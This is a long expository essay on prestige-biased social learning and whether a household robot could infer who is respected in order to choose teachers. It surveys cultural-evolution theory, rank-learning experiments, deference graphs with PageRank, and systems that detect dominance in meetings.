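# Whether a robot could infer prestige and use it to decide whose values to learn

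## Prestige, success and credibility

A household robot that learns from the people around it will sometimes receive conflicting instructions. Suppose one works in a three-generation family's kitchen. The grandmother tells it to fillet a fish from the tail, the father tells it to start behind the head, and the teenage daughter tells it not to buy fish at all. The robot cannot obey all three, and nobody has told it how to rank them, so it has to work out whom to learn from.

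People face the same problem from childhood, and they deal with it partly by noticing whom others respect. If the father stops talking whenever the grandmother picks up a knife, and the neighbours come round to ask how she fillets fish, a newcomer who knows nothing about fish has some reason to watch her. Researchers call this habit prestige bias. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, explain that "bias" here means only a systematic departure from choosing a teacher at random, not a fault. A robot could similarly observe who defers to whom, infer who has prestige, and learn from those people how to fillet a fish. It might also learn from them what to care about, which is a much larger step.

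### Why learners are selective

Social learning is learning by observing other people or being taught by them, rather than by one's own trial and error. It is attractive because it takes less effort and carries less risk. A person who eats the mushrooms her neighbours eat, for example, avoids the risk of testing mushrooms herself. But Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) point out in *Cognitive culture*, a review of research on social learning, that copied information may be out of date, misleading or wrong for the copier's own circumstances.

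In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers built a small mathematical model of individual learning and copying. *Model 18*, a tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, works through a version of it. Some agents learn individually, which lowers their fitness by *c* but gives them a probability *p* of finding the right behaviour, which raises it by *b*. From a baseline of 1, their expected fitness is 1 + *pb* − *c*, or 1.3 when *p* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. The other agents copy a random member of the previous generation, and copying itself doesn't lower their fitness. Each generation, the environment has a one-in-ten chance of changing, which makes every behaviour inherited from the past wrong.

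Copiers do well while they are rare, because they mostly copy agents who have tried things out for themselves. They therefore multiply until they are mostly copying other copiers, whose behaviour nobody has checked since the last change. In the tutorial's simulation, they settle at around 80% of the population. At that point the two kinds of agent must do equally well on average, since otherwise one would still be displacing the other. Individual learners always average 1.3, so copiers do too, and the population is no better off than if nobody copied anyone. This result is called Rogers' paradox.

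Selective copying solves this problem. A "critical" learner, who copies first and then experiments if the copied behaviour fails, does better under most conditions than agents that only copy or only experiment. Rendell and colleagues also warn against reading too much into Rogers' original model. Indiscriminate copying can work well where learning alone puts an agent at a large disadvantage and many of the available behaviours are good enough. In a computer tournament between learning strategies for simulated agents, the winner relied almost entirely on copying, even though copying was prone to error. Those agents could store many behaviours and drop one that worked badly, which agents in Rogers' model cannot do. Even so, most of the strategies in Rendell and colleagues' survey are rules about when to copy (when uncertain, say, or dissatisfied) or whom to copy (the majority, kin, the old,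 the successful or the prestigious), and the robot in the kitchen needs a rule of the second kind.

### Henrich and Gil-White's theory

Competence is often hard to see, which makes it difficult to follow the obvious rule of copying whoever is best at the task. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, give the example of hunting large animals that live far apart. A hunter's catch depends heavily on luck, so an observer can learn little about skill from a few days' catches.

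Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, proposed that humans evolved a way round this difficulty. Their "information goods" theory treats what a skilled person knows as a good that others want and will give something in return for. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) later restated the theory as a sequence of three steps in *The Big Man Mechanism*, which the account below follows.

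1. As our ancestors became better at learning from one another, it began to matter whom they learned from. Natural selection favoured those who could rank potential teachers (the psychological literature calls them "models") by their likely skill and knowledge.
2. Learners then competed for time with the best teachers, and they competed by offering deference: help with the teacher's projects, gifts, public praise, a respectful silence in conversation. Deference bought access.
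3. All this deference was visible. A newcomer who could not yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one could see whom the other learners watched, listened to and imitated, and could start there.

The robot would need only the third step of the theory, the short cut. It lives in the house, so it doesn't have to defer to people to gain their company. But it does need other people to have taken the first two steps already. If nobody in the household had formed a view about anybody's cooking, there would be no deference for the robot to observe. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes prestige as a "collectively-produced indirect cue of skill". Each observer gets only a few noisy glimpses of how good someone is, and the pattern of deference may combine them.

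Jiménez and Mesoudi infer from the theory that people should rely on prestige as a short cut only when they can neither learn easily on their own nor judge a teacher's skill directly. When they can see results, they should use those instead.

This view also implies that learners will copy too much. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who wants to become a great hunter and studies the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats carrots, prays before he shoots, blackens his face with charcoal and puts a third feather on his arrows. Some of these habits may help, but she cannot tell which, so she copies most or all of them. Copying "in bundles" is wasteful, but on this view a learner who copied only what she understood would do worse, because even the practitioners do not fully understand why their methods work.

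### Prestige and its neighbours

Deference is the attention, imitation, yielding or respect that one person gives another. Prestige is standing that rests on freely given deference, while dominance is standing that rests on force or the threat of it. Henrich and Gil-White drew this distinction in the same paper, and later work has kept it. For example, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) treat fear and respect as separate routes to rank in *Two Ways to the Top*. Notability is being widely known or written about, for good reasons or bad.

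Prestige and success are facts about a person's position among others. Credibility, by contrast, is how far a learner *should* rely on a teacher on a given matter, which depends on whether the teacher is competent in that matter and honest about it. A brilliant cook who gives her rivals false recipes is competent but not credible to them.

A learner who cannot observe credibility has to rely on cues. A success cue is a visible sign of how well someone has performed, such as a catch, a score or a clean fillet. A prestige cue is a visible sign of how others treat someone. In experiments with young children by Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), the "prestigious" adult differed from the other adult only in that bystanders looked at her more. Jiménez and Mesoudi also count a suit, a doctor's title or a confident manner as prestige cues. They call these first-order cues, because a learner observes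 them directly in the person, and they call how other learners behave toward that person a second-order cue. They consider second-order cues considerably harder to fake. Anyone can act confident, but it is difficult to get other people to seek you out year after year.

In easy cases, skill, success, prestige and credibility go together. The best cook in a village is skilled, her dishes show it, people freely admire her, and a learner would do well to listen to her. In other cases, a person has some of these qualities without the others.

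When a feared boss comes in, her staff fall silent, watch her face and do as she asks. On camera, this might look much like the respect apprentices show a master, but the staff are yielding to a threat. The threat need not be physical. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019), Brand and Mesoudi include withholding resources, which covers a boss who can stop someone's pay. Her standing is therefore dominance, and her staff's silence is no evidence that she knows anything. Real bosses seldom rely on fear alone. Henrich and colleagues describe the "Big Man" of Melanesia, a leader without formal office, who may have an inner circle drawn by his knowledge, a wider group who want the benefits he can hand out, and an outer group who comply because he can coerce them. Dominance and prestige may also be too few categories. Valković argues in *Power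 and cultural evolution* (2026) that they are not adequate concepts for describing power, and an employee who obeys a manager out of contractual duty, without fear or admiration, does seem to fit neither category well.

A notorious criminal has high notability. Newspapers write about him, strangers recognise him, and people stare when he enters a courtroom. A robot that counted glances or mentions would rank him near the top of the town, although hardly anyone there respects him or would take his advice. He may still have real prestige among other criminals, because prestige is always standing within some group, and groups admire different things. Jiménez and Mesoudi remark that a multicoloured mohawk may raise a person's standing among punks, where a suit would not. An observer therefore has to know which group's deference it is seeing.

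The opposite failure occurs with a craftsman who makes superb chairs in a shed and sells them to a few neighbours. He has no apprentices and nobody writes about him, so he has almost no prestige, and a learner who relied on prestige cues alone would overlook him. He is still credible about joinery, and anyone who sits on one of his chairs can observe the success cues.

The last case is a celebrity who speaks outside her field, such as a champion sprinter who recommends a medical treatment. She earned her prestige through skill, but not skill in medicine. Brand and colleagues show that Henrich and Gil-White's paper supports two views of whether prestige carries over between fields. Henrich and Gil-White first write that prestige can stay within a field, so a person who admires a friend's computer skills may feel no special deference towards the grass hockey player whom the friend admires.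 Later they write that prestigious people are influential beyond their expertise, which copying in bundles would explain. Following someone outside her field can be reasonable, because some of what makes a person succeed, such as self-discipline, may carry over. Brand and colleagues suggest that it makes sense to the extent that success in the two fields is correlated. Success in sprinting is probably not correlated closely enough with success in pharmacology for the sprinter's prestige to be a useful guide for a patient.

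### Skills and values

The family has two disagreements about the fish. The grandmother and the father disagree about how to fillet it, which is a question of skill. The robot could in principle try both methods and compare how many bones each leaves in and how much flesh each leaves on the carcass. The daughter and the grandmother disagree about values, that is, about what is worth pursuing or respecting. The daughter thinks it wrong to kill the animal for dinner, while her grandmother thinks a meal the whole family has shared every Friday for forty years is worth keeping. The filleting results have no bearing on this disagreement, but facts such as whether fish feel pain do. A biologist might have real expertise on those facts, but how much the pain should count against the Friday meal is a separate question.

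Human learners do not separate skills from values. Henrich and colleagues list motivations and norms alongside techniques among the things people acquire from others, and the girl who copies the hunter's arrows also copies his prayer. People also defer to others for both. The anthropologist Radcliffe-Brown, whom Henrich and colleagues quote, wrote that the Andaman Islanders respected a man for skill in hunting and warfare, and also for generosity, kindness and an even temper. Someone who saw younger men bringing him presents could not tell from the presents which of these qualities they admired.

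### The argument

The case for letting a robot use prestige to choose whose values it learns can be set out in four premises.

1. A machine can detect and represent prestige.
2. Prestige indicates competence.
3. Prestige tells the machine something it could not as easily estimate directly.
4. A teacher's competence is a reason to adopt that teacher's values.

If all four are true, a machine has some reason to learn its values from people with prestige.

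The first premise requires more than counting who looks at whom. The robot would have to distinguish the respect apprentices show from the silence around a feared boss and the stares a criminal attracts. It would also have to track which group respects the person, and for what. The second premise can hold even if a few skilled craftsmen work unnoticed, since an indicator can be useful without being perfect. But it has to hold often enough, and in the area the robot is learning about. Experiments and field studies with people have given mixed results on this. The third premise is a comparison, and the result may be different for a robot than for a person. A child cannot remember how each of forty fish turned out and who prepared it, but a robot might. If it can also judge the quality of the fish, it has less need to know whom the neighbours admire.

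The first three premises would be enough to justify using prestige to find a teacher of filleting, but not to decide whether to buy the fish. That also requires the fourth premise, which a person could reject while accepting the first three, because they think the grandmother's skill at filleting is separate from her view of animals.

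## What an artificial agent needs in order to represent prestige

A robot needs a way to represent prestige before it can use it. A programmer could choose among four structures, from simplest to most complex: a learned link between a visible cue and reward, a single score for each person's standing, a graph of who defers to whom, and a model of what people believe about one another's competence. The simpler structures need less data, but a robot using them would confuse prestige with other things. A feared boss, a notorious criminal, an unknown craftsman and a sprinter who recommends a medical treatment are useful test cases because each exposes a failure in at least one of the structures.

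### A link between a cue and reward

Suppose the robot copies a cook in a tall white hat and the dish turns out well. It could store a number *V* for tall white hats and adjust it after every attempt:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the reward the robot received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If *V* starts at 0, α is 0.2 and three dishes in a row earn a reward of 1, *V* rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. After a few more such rewards, the robot will follow anyone in a tall white hat. Simulated agents in an experiment called Goal Cycle had a similar cue, a colour that showed how well another agent had been doing.

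The great advantage of the link between cue and payoff is that it works on strangers. The robot can enter a restaurant where it knows nobody and pick out the chef by the hat. But the link contains no information about how other people regard the chef, even when the cue involves them. If the cue is a room falling silent, the robot will learn to follow the boss whenever doing what she wants has paid off, even if the only payoff was that she stopped shouting. If the cue is people staring, it may follow the criminal. It will overlook the craftsman, because he has no hat and nobody is watching him.

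The sprinter's medal may have been an excellent guide at the running track, but the robot would use the same *V* in a pharmacy. It could store separate values for tracks and pharmacies, but then it would have to act on some bad medical advice to learn that medals are no guide to medicine.

### One score for each person

The robot could instead assign a number to each person it knows. It could learn this number by raising it when the person comes out ahead of someone else and lowering it when they come out behind. An experiment on how people learn social ranks shows why this is harder than it looks.

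Kumaran, Banino and colleagues (2016), in *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning*, had 28 people learn who held more power in two fictitious companies, each with nine members in a strict order. On training trials, participants saw two members of adjacent ranks, such as the fourth and the fifth, guessed which had more power, and learned whether they were right. On test trials, the two members were further apart in rank, such as the fourth and the sixth, and there was no feedback. Participants had to infer the answer rather than recall it, by reasoning that the fourth outranks the fifth and the fifth outranks the sixth, so the fourth outranks the sixth.

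The updating rule for white hats fails at this task. Everyone except the top and bottom members loses to the person directly above them and beats the person directly below, so the seven people in the middle all win about half the time and end up with about the same value. The Elo system for rating chess players avoids this problem by making the size of each change depend on the opponent's rating. A player rated 200 points below her opponent should win about 24% of their games. If the largest possible change is 20 points, she gains about 15 for winning, while her opponent would have gained only about 5.

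Kumaran and colleagues compared an Elo-like model with a Bayesian one. The Bayesian model keeps a large set of guesses, each covering the power of all nine people, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit each new result. How much the guesses vary for each person measures the model's uncertainty about that person. A result for the fourth and fifth members can also shift its estimate of the sixth, whereas the Elo-like model updates only its estimates of the two people in the trial. Participants needed about 200 trials to become proficient even though the feedback was never wrong, so the researchers imitated forgetting by letting the guesses drift over time.

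The Bayesian model better explained the choices of 22 of the 28 participants when the company included the participant, and of 23 when it included a close friend. It also better predicted how quickly they answered and how confident they felt. Its advantage came mostly from the first half of the experiment, when people were still unsure of the order. In that half it scored 185.0 against 201.8 on a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better. In the second half the scores were nearly equal, at 109.3 and 111.7. Kumaran and colleagues add that other approximate forms of Bayesian inference might fit just as well, so the evidence supports tracking uncertainty more strongly than it supports their particular algorithm.

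A prestige score alone can give the craftsman in the shed, whom nobody has judged, the same middling number as a man whom everybody has judged mediocre. If the robot also recorded how uncertain each score was, it could tell the two men apart and decide that the craftsman is worth visiting.

A robot that learned rank the way participants did in the 2016 experiment would know the boss's rank but not whether to take her advice. The experiment was about power, and the feedback told participants who had more of it, so they didn't have to work out whether that power rested on respect or fear. People do use rank in other decisions. In *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies* (Kumaran, Melo and Duzel, 2012), participants learned a social hierarchy and then used it to guide their investments. People also seem to notice rank even when they don't need it.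 When participants in the 2016 experiment only had to say which company a person belonged to, activity in the left amygdala and the front of the hippocampus still varied with that person's rank.

The score could represent admiration instead of power. In the essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring* (2024), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that Beth admires Alice to the extent that Beth's brain attaches positive "valence" to the thought of Alice. Valence is roughly how attractive or repellent a thought is. In his example, Alice is a famous singer and Beth is a teenage fan. If Alice likes a certain bar, Beth assumes it must be wonderful. Byrnes thinks this kind of admiration is central to prestige and has very little to do with dominance, so the boss's frightened staff would not give her a high score.

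A single feeling about a person is still too coarse for the other cases. Byrnes says he could "like / admire" Genghis Khan, in his special sense of the phrase, while knowing that the man was responsible for tens of millions of deaths and was no role model. The criminal might also get a high score because he is exciting to think about. The sprinter's score would apply at the pharmacy as well as on the track, just as Beth's feeling for Alice's songs spreads to Alice's taste in bars.

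Byrnes has since withdrawn much of the essay, and one of his corrections matters for building a robot. He had argued that if Beth admires Alice and Alice skateboards, the good feeling will spread to skateboarding and Beth will want to try it. In May 2025 he decided that this effect would not last, because Beth's brain would learn that the thought of Alice skateboarding is rewarding but the thought of skateboarding herself is not. He kept a different explanation, in which Beth takes up skateboarding because she imagines that Alice would think well of her for it. By June 2026 he considered very little of the essay worth reading, and had replaced its central drive, a desire to feel admired, with a broader one that he calls "Approval Reward". If the correction is right, a high score for a person does not by itself make a learner copy that person, so the programmer has to specify separately what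 the robot should do with the score.

### Scores that depend on other learners

Prestige comes from what other people do, so an agent's score for someone's prestige should change as others change their minds about whom to follow. The difference between first-order cues (in the person) and second-order cues (in how others treat the person) matters a great deal. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) used simulations to compare the two in *Formalising prestige bias*, and say theirs is the first formal model of prestige built on second-order cues.

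Each of their simulations contained 100 agents, and each agent had one of two behaviours, labelled 0 and 1. At every step each agent chose another agent to copy, or itself, and took on that agent's behaviour. The behaviour then had a small chance μ of flipping at random. The probability of choosing agent *k* was

*q*ₖ = *v*ₖ^ξ / Σₙ *v*ₙ^ξ

where *v* is an agent's prestige and ξ is the strength of the prestige bias. When ξ is 0, all agents are equally likely to be someone's choice.

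In the first-order version, ten agents had a prestige of 10 for the whole run and the other ninety had a prestige of 1. A learner is ten times as likely to pick a given prestigious agent as a given ordinary one if ξ is 1, but only about two and a half times as likely if ξ is 0.4. In the second-order version, an agent's prestige was the number of times agents had previously chosen to copy it. Every agent began with a prestige of 1, and the first round of choices was random. Nakata and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 steps, with ξ between 0 and 1.

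When behaviours rarely flipped (μ = 0.0005), the results were similar whether prestige was fixed or depended on past copying. One behaviour soon spread to nearly everybody, and the other occasionally replaced it. When behaviours flipped more often (μ = 0.01), a population with fixed prestige wavered between the two behaviours, and neither took over for long. When prestige depended on past copying, one behaviour still became dominant, but the other kept displacing it, often abruptly. At ξ = 1, between 80% and 100% of the population could switch in a single step.

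Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to inequality in prestige. When ten agents are equally prestigious, their random changes partly cancel out, so a change in any one of them has a limited effect. When being copied makes an agent more prestigious and so more likely to be copied again, a few agents gain most of the prestige, and if one of them changes its behaviour, a large part of the population follows. The researchers suggest that fixed but sufficiently unequal prestige could produce similar swings, which would mean that the swings come from the inequality rather than from changes in prestige over time.

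The model is too extreme to describe a real village. In the second-order version, prestige concentrated on one agent, which almost everyone copied and nobody displaced. Nakata and colleagues call this impractical for real data and suggest having learners pick at random from a list of the most prestigious agents instead. Neither behaviour in the simulation was better than the other, so the results cannot show whether copying prestigious agents is beneficial. But they do show that an agent can gain a large following without skill. All the agents started equal and early choices were random, yet one still ended up with nearly all the prestige. A robot that counted followers would rank that agent first, and if it then copied the agent, it would add another follower.

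### A graph of who defers to whom

A count of followers leaves out who the followers are. The robot can keep that information in a directed graph, where each person is a point and arrows run from those who defer to those they defer to. To help the robot find teachers, each arrow needs a weight for the amount of deference, a label for its subject, and a mark for whether it is freely given. For example, an arrow from the father to the grandmother might have a high weight, the subject "fish" and the mark "free".

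With these labels, the robot can handle three of the hard cases. It can mark the arrows from the boss's staff as unfree and leave them out. It can draw no arrow from a person who merely stares at the criminal, and record the deference of other burglars under "burglary". The sprinter has thousands of arrows labelled "sprinting" but few or none from people who defer to her knowledge of medicine. The craftsman remains a problem because he has only two or three arrows, from the neighbours who bought his chairs.

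But suppose one of those neighbours is the most respected joiner in the county. Her opinion of a chair should count for more than that of someone who has never held a chisel. A recursive score does this by making each person's standing depend on the standing of those who defer to them. *Collective minds*, a review of how social networks shape thinking, distinguishes two measures. Degree centrality counts a person's connections. Eigenvector centrality also takes account of how influential those connections are. Applied to deference, it gives each person *j* a score

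*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s attention that goes to person *j*. The definition looks circular, because nobody's score is known until everyone else's is. A computer can get round this by giving everyone an equal score, letting each person pass theirs along their arrows, and repeating until the numbers settle.

In a hypothetical group of four people, Ana and Dee attend only to Ben, Ben attends only to Cal, and Cal divides his attention equally between Ben and Dee.

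| Person | Attends to | Attention received | Recursive score | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Ben | Cal | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Cal | Ben and Dee, half each | 1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Dee | Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Although Ben gets two and a half times as much attention as Cal by simple counting, their recursive scores are equal. Only Ben attends to Cal, but he gives Cal all his attention, so Cal receives Ben's full score of 0.4. Cal passes half of that to Dee, who gets 0.2. Ben receives the other half of Cal's score and all of Dee's, for a total of 0.4. Ana's attention adds nothing to Ben's score because nobody attends to her, so her own score is zero.

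Giving Ana no say seems harsh. PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives her a little. In the usual version, 85% of the total score moves along the arrows and everyone gets an equal share of the remaining 15%. Ana then has a small score, so her attention puts Ben slightly ahead of Cal.

The equal share also limits the damage from mutual admiration. If Cal stopped attending to Dee and attended only to Ben, then Ben and Cal would attend only to each other. The purely recursive rule would then give them the entire score, even if fifty newcomers like Ana began to follow Dee. PageRank would give Dee some credit for the fifty, though Ben and Cal would still gain from admiring each other.

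Recursive scoring makes the labels on the arrows more important because it spreads any mistake in them. Suppose Ben is the best baker in the village and watches Cal for tips on football. If the graph doesn't record subjects, Cal would score as high as Ben, and the robot might go to Cal to learn about bread. The robot would then repeat the mistake in the sprinter's case, even though nobody in the village had made it. Or suppose the others watch Ben because they are afraid of him. Then Ben's standing rests on fear, and so does Cal's, although nobody is afraid of Cal. Before calculating any scores, the robot needs to separate the subjects and remove arrows that represent attention that isn't freely given.

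People appear to store at least a rough version of such a graph. Schwyck, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Neural encoding of novel social networks*, taught people an invented network of ten members and thirteen friendships, then showed them the members' faces in a brain scanner. They assigned faces to positions at random so that appearance would not reveal popularity. In the 30 people whose scans they analysed, activity in regions associated with visual attention and with thinking about other minds reflected how many friends each member had. But the network was hard to learn, and only 31 of the 78 people recruited learned it well enough to go on to the scanner.

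Outside the laboratory, a coarse picture may be more useful at first. Aslarus, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Early insight into social network structure predicts climbing the social ladder*, followed 187 first-year university students as they formed a new network. The students who later became most influential had understood its communities and cliques accurately early on. Detailed early knowledge of particular friendships did not lead to gains in influence. Both studies examine friendship, which differs from deference, and their learners have human memories. A robot could easily store every arrow among a few hundred people, so its main difficulty is deciding what each arrow means.

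### A model of what people believe

The robot has to infer the labels on the graph. To decide whether the boss's staff are silent freely, it has to work out why they are silent. One possible reason is that they think she knows something. The most complex of the four structures therefore represents what each person believes about who is competent, at what, and on what grounds. The robot can then treat deference as evidence about those beliefs, while weighing other explanations for it.

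Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that the staff believe the boss is skilled. It assumes they would be 90% likely to fall silent if they believed this and 30% likely if they didn't. When they do fall silent, Bayes' theorem raises the chance to 75%. Now suppose the robot learns that she dismisses people who talk while she is in the room. The staff would be 90% likely to fall silent whatever they thought of her, so their silence is no evidence of what they believe, and the chance goes back to 50%. A better test would be what they do when they have nothing to fear from her, such as whether they still ask her advice after leaving the company.

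The same reasoning deals with the self-feeding prestige in Nakata and colleagues' simulation. Suppose that each neighbour is three times as likely to ask the grandmother about fish if she is skilled as if she isn't, and that the robot again starts from even odds. One neighbour's visit raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. If ten neighbours have each eaten her fish and judged for themselves, each visit multiplies the odds by three, and her skill becomes almost certain. If nine of them came only because they saw the first one go, their visits add no evidence, and the chance stays at 75%. The graph would show ten arrows in both cases, so the robot could tell them apart only if it had a record of why each neighbour came.

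Representing people's beliefs helps with the remaining cases too. People stare at the criminal out of curiosity or fear, neither of which requires them to think well of him. The sprinter's admirers have seen her run but have no comparable evidence about her grasp of medicine, so even a sincere belief that she is right about a treatment should carry little weight. The robot can represent the fact that hardly anyone has seen the craftsman's chairs, so it need not count the lack of deference against him, though it would still have to try a chair to find out whether he is any good.

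It matters which attitudes the robot models. In a first version of his essay, from 2023, Byrnes went beyond one person's feeling about another and placed the core of social status in what people believe others feel when they think of someone. A reader objected in the comments that status is separate from good or bad feeling. A person can safely predict that others will feel pleasantly about a couch, but couches have no status. A humble, helpful student may be liked by the whole class without having much status. The reader also argued that powerful politicians keep their status among people who detest them, but allowed that this example might confuse status with dominance.

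Byrnes meant his account to cover only prestige, so the politicians are weak evidence against it. The student is stronger evidence, because a robot could learn from her classmates' warmth that she is pleasant company, but not whether they would copy her homework. It would also be a mistake to infer from dislike that people doubt someone's competence, since a patient may dislike a surgeon and still want her to operate. To choose teachers, the robot should therefore model people's beliefs about competence and treat liking as a separate attitude.

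A model of beliefs requires much more from the robot than a score does. The robot has to estimate what each person thinks of every other person in each subject, and keep some idea of what each person has seen. In a village of 100 people with ten subjects, that means 99,000 beliefs about other people, most of which nobody will ever express in front of a camera. The robot would have to fill the gaps with assumptions, and the numbers in the example of the boss show how much its conclusions depend on them. If it assumed that frightened and respectful staff behave alike in every situation, it could never tell them apart by watching.

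## How well machines detect status in scenes and in text

Since the 2000s, engineers have built systems that watch or listen to a meeting and pick out the person in charge. These systems turn speech, movement and glances into a judgement about people's standing, which is part of what the robot in the kitchen would have to do. Language models learn about standing from what people have written about one another. Both kinds of system can pick up signs of status, but in the studies below neither had to work out why people defer.

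### Who runs the meeting

Jayagopi, Hung and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Dominance in Group Conversations Using Nonverbal Activity Cues*, cut recordings of four-person teams designing a remote control into 59 five-minute segments. Three people watched each segment and ranked the participants by how dominant they seemed. In 34 segments, all three agreed on who was most dominant.

The simplest method, which needed no training, added up one quantity for each participant, such as seconds spent talking, and picked the person with the largest total. Talking time identified the most dominant person in 29 of the 34 segments (85.3%), compared with 25% for guessing. Head and hand movement, with the sound off, did so in 26 (76.5%). A trained classifier that combined interruptions with the length, number and loudness of speaking turns got 31 right (91.2%), but the difference from talking time alone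 isn't statistically significant. Interruptions were a poor cue on their own, and adding video to audio didn't improve the results.

These results came from favourable conditions. When the researchers added 23 segments on which only two of the three judges agreed, the accuracy of using talking time to identify the most dominant person fell to 77.2%. Every participant wore a headset microphone, which people would not normally do at a family dinner. In 24 of the 34 easier segments, the most dominant person was playing the project manager, so a system that always chose the project manager would have scored 71% without using the recording.

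It is also unclear what the system detected. In this research, "dominance" means behaviour that visibly exerts power or influence over others, which is broader than status based on force. The judges received no definition. If everyone in a segment listened to one person, a judge might well have ranked her first, whether the others were learning from her or afraid of her.

In *Predicting Two Facets of Social Verticality in Meetings from Five-Minute Time Slices*, Jayagopi, Ba and colleagues (2008) used the same recordings to test whether the cues that reveal dominance also reveal formal status. They tried to identify both the project manager and the most dominant person, who were the same person in 37 of 57 segments. The other 20 segments are more informative because a cue can't favour both roles when different people hold them.

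| Cue | Most dominant person (57 segments) | Project manager (57 segments) | Project manager when someone else was most dominant (20 segments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking time | 70.8% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Being looked at | 58.5% | 45.6% | 15% |
| Interrupting successfully | 51.5% | 47.4% | 30% |
| Being first to speak after someone else starts | 50.3% | 66.7% | 50% |

No method could have scored above 86.5% in the column for the most dominant person, because the judges sometimes disagreed. Talking time and being looked at were both worse than chance at identifying a manager who wasn't dominant. Responding quickly was a much better cue, probably because the manager's job was to keep the meeting moving.

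The researchers also applied a recursive score, of the kind PageRank uses, to glances. It identified the most dominant person in 56.1% of segments, slightly fewer than the total time others spent looking at each person did. A group of four may be too small for recursion to help. The gaze data were also poor, since the software identified what a person was looking at only about 52% of the time. Better tracking might raise all the figures for attention.

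Even a machine that did these tasks perfectly would not be detecting prestige, because the organisers assigned the roles at random and the manager's status reflected neither skill nor admiration. But the study does show that a machine can't use attention as a general measure of standing, because people looked at whoever was speaking, who was often not the manager.

Attention remains a useful cue. *Multimodality in Group Communication Research*, a 2024 review, reports that leaders receive considerably more eye contact and visual attention than followers. *Emergent Leadership Detection Across Datasets* (2019) found that a system could predict who would emerge as leader in recordings from a dataset it had not trained on, which makes it less likely that such systems learn only patterns specific to one meeting room.

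### Who leads and who follows

A robot could also look for people whose movements others follow. Lombardi, Warren and di Bernardo (2020), in *Leadership emergence in walking groups*, asked the people in each of two groups to walk together and to turn or change speed whenever they liked. The researchers compared the movements of each pair of walkers at different time lags. If Ben's turns best match the turns Ana made half a second earlier, for example, Ana is probably leading Ben. Leadership depended partly on a person's usual way of walking and partly on their position in the group. Someone at the front may lead only because the people behind can see her.

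*Mining and modeling complex leadership-followership dynamics of movement data* (2020) describes a way to turn such observations into a network. At each moment, it divides the individuals into factions, each with a leader. It then calculates

support(*i*, *j*) = (moments when *i* is in *j*'s faction) / (all moments)

and draws an arrow from *i* to *j* if the result is above a threshold. If Dee is in Ben's faction for 60 of 100 moments, for instance, the arrow from Dee to Ben has a weight of 0.6. This is a working version of the graph of who defers to whom, but without labels for the subject of the deference or for whether people give it freely. The method treats the weight as a proxy for loyalty, which is a generous reading. Prisoners who walk behind a guard all day would have a support of 1.

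Leading also doesn't show that someone is good at the task. In *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024), people working in pairs often saw whoever set the pace as the leader, and some said the slower worker was leading. The faster worker has to wait for the slower one, so the slower one sets the pace. If the grandmother slows everyone down because her knife is blunt, a robot that looked only at timing might conclude that she is the expert.

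Robots can estimate whether a person is leading or following while they interact, though it is much harder to tell why someone follows. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), a robot cannot observe the person's role directly, so it keeps a belief about the role and updates it by Bayesian inference. The model also allows the person to change roles in response to what the robot does, and the robot accounts for this when planning its movements. In *LeadVLA* (2026), a robot leads a person along a route and has to detect whether the person is keeping up. The paper simulates followers who behave in different ways, including one who never sets off, in which case the robot should usually stop and wait.

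Some systems analyze both what people do and what they say. *Leadership Assessment in Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Team Training* (2025) uses video from cameras and eye trackers worn by the team. It counts eye contact when the leader and a colleague look at each other's faces at the same time. It also uses ChatGPT to sort the leader's remarks into direct orders, undirected orders, planning and task assignment. The system is given the leader's identity, but a robot could similarly use a language model to distinguish people who give orders from people whose advice others request.

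A robot could also learn what to expect of strangers. In *Who, how, where*, Wagner and Doshi gave a simulated robot descriptions of people in photographs of classrooms, restaurants and nursing homes. Crowd workers had recorded each person's appearance, actions and nearby objects. The robot grouped similar cases and used them to predict, for example, how people with a certain appearance would act. The experiment did not involve status, but a similar method might learn that people in white coats tend to give instructions in hospitals. This link between a visible cue and behaviour would have the same weaknesses as the link between tall white hats and good cooking.

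None of these systems separates freely given deference from fear. They estimate who dominates a conversation, who has a formal role or who moves after whom, and a feared boss and an admired grandmother could look the same on each measure. More accurate gaze tracking would not solve this, because the problem is what the researchers chose to predict. Jayagopi and colleagues cite Dunbar and Burgoon's observation that outside judges may track visible behaviour more closely, whereas participants know about their continuing relationship. An employee knows whether she went quiet because she was interested or because she feared for her job. Researchers could ask each participant privately how much they respect and how much they fear each of the others, then test whether a system can predict the two ratings separately.

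### How renown gets into text

Text often gives the reasons for people's behaviour, which a recording lacks. A writer may say that a man's followers obeyed him because he had shot the last person who refused, or that a cook's neighbours visited because they wanted her recipe. Text also records renown more directly. Biographies list prizes, scientists cite one another, newspapers introduce people by their titles, and social media sites display follower counts.

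A language model could learn about status from such text without anyone deliberately teaching it. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing. If a story says, "The surgeon said it was appendicitis, so they", the next words probably describe an operation. If a six-year-old had said it, the next words would more likely describe ringing a doctor. A model that takes the speaker into account will make better predictions, so training rewards it for representing the difference. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, hold that training data reflect human preferences about credibility and that language models learn these preferences from the data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different texts.

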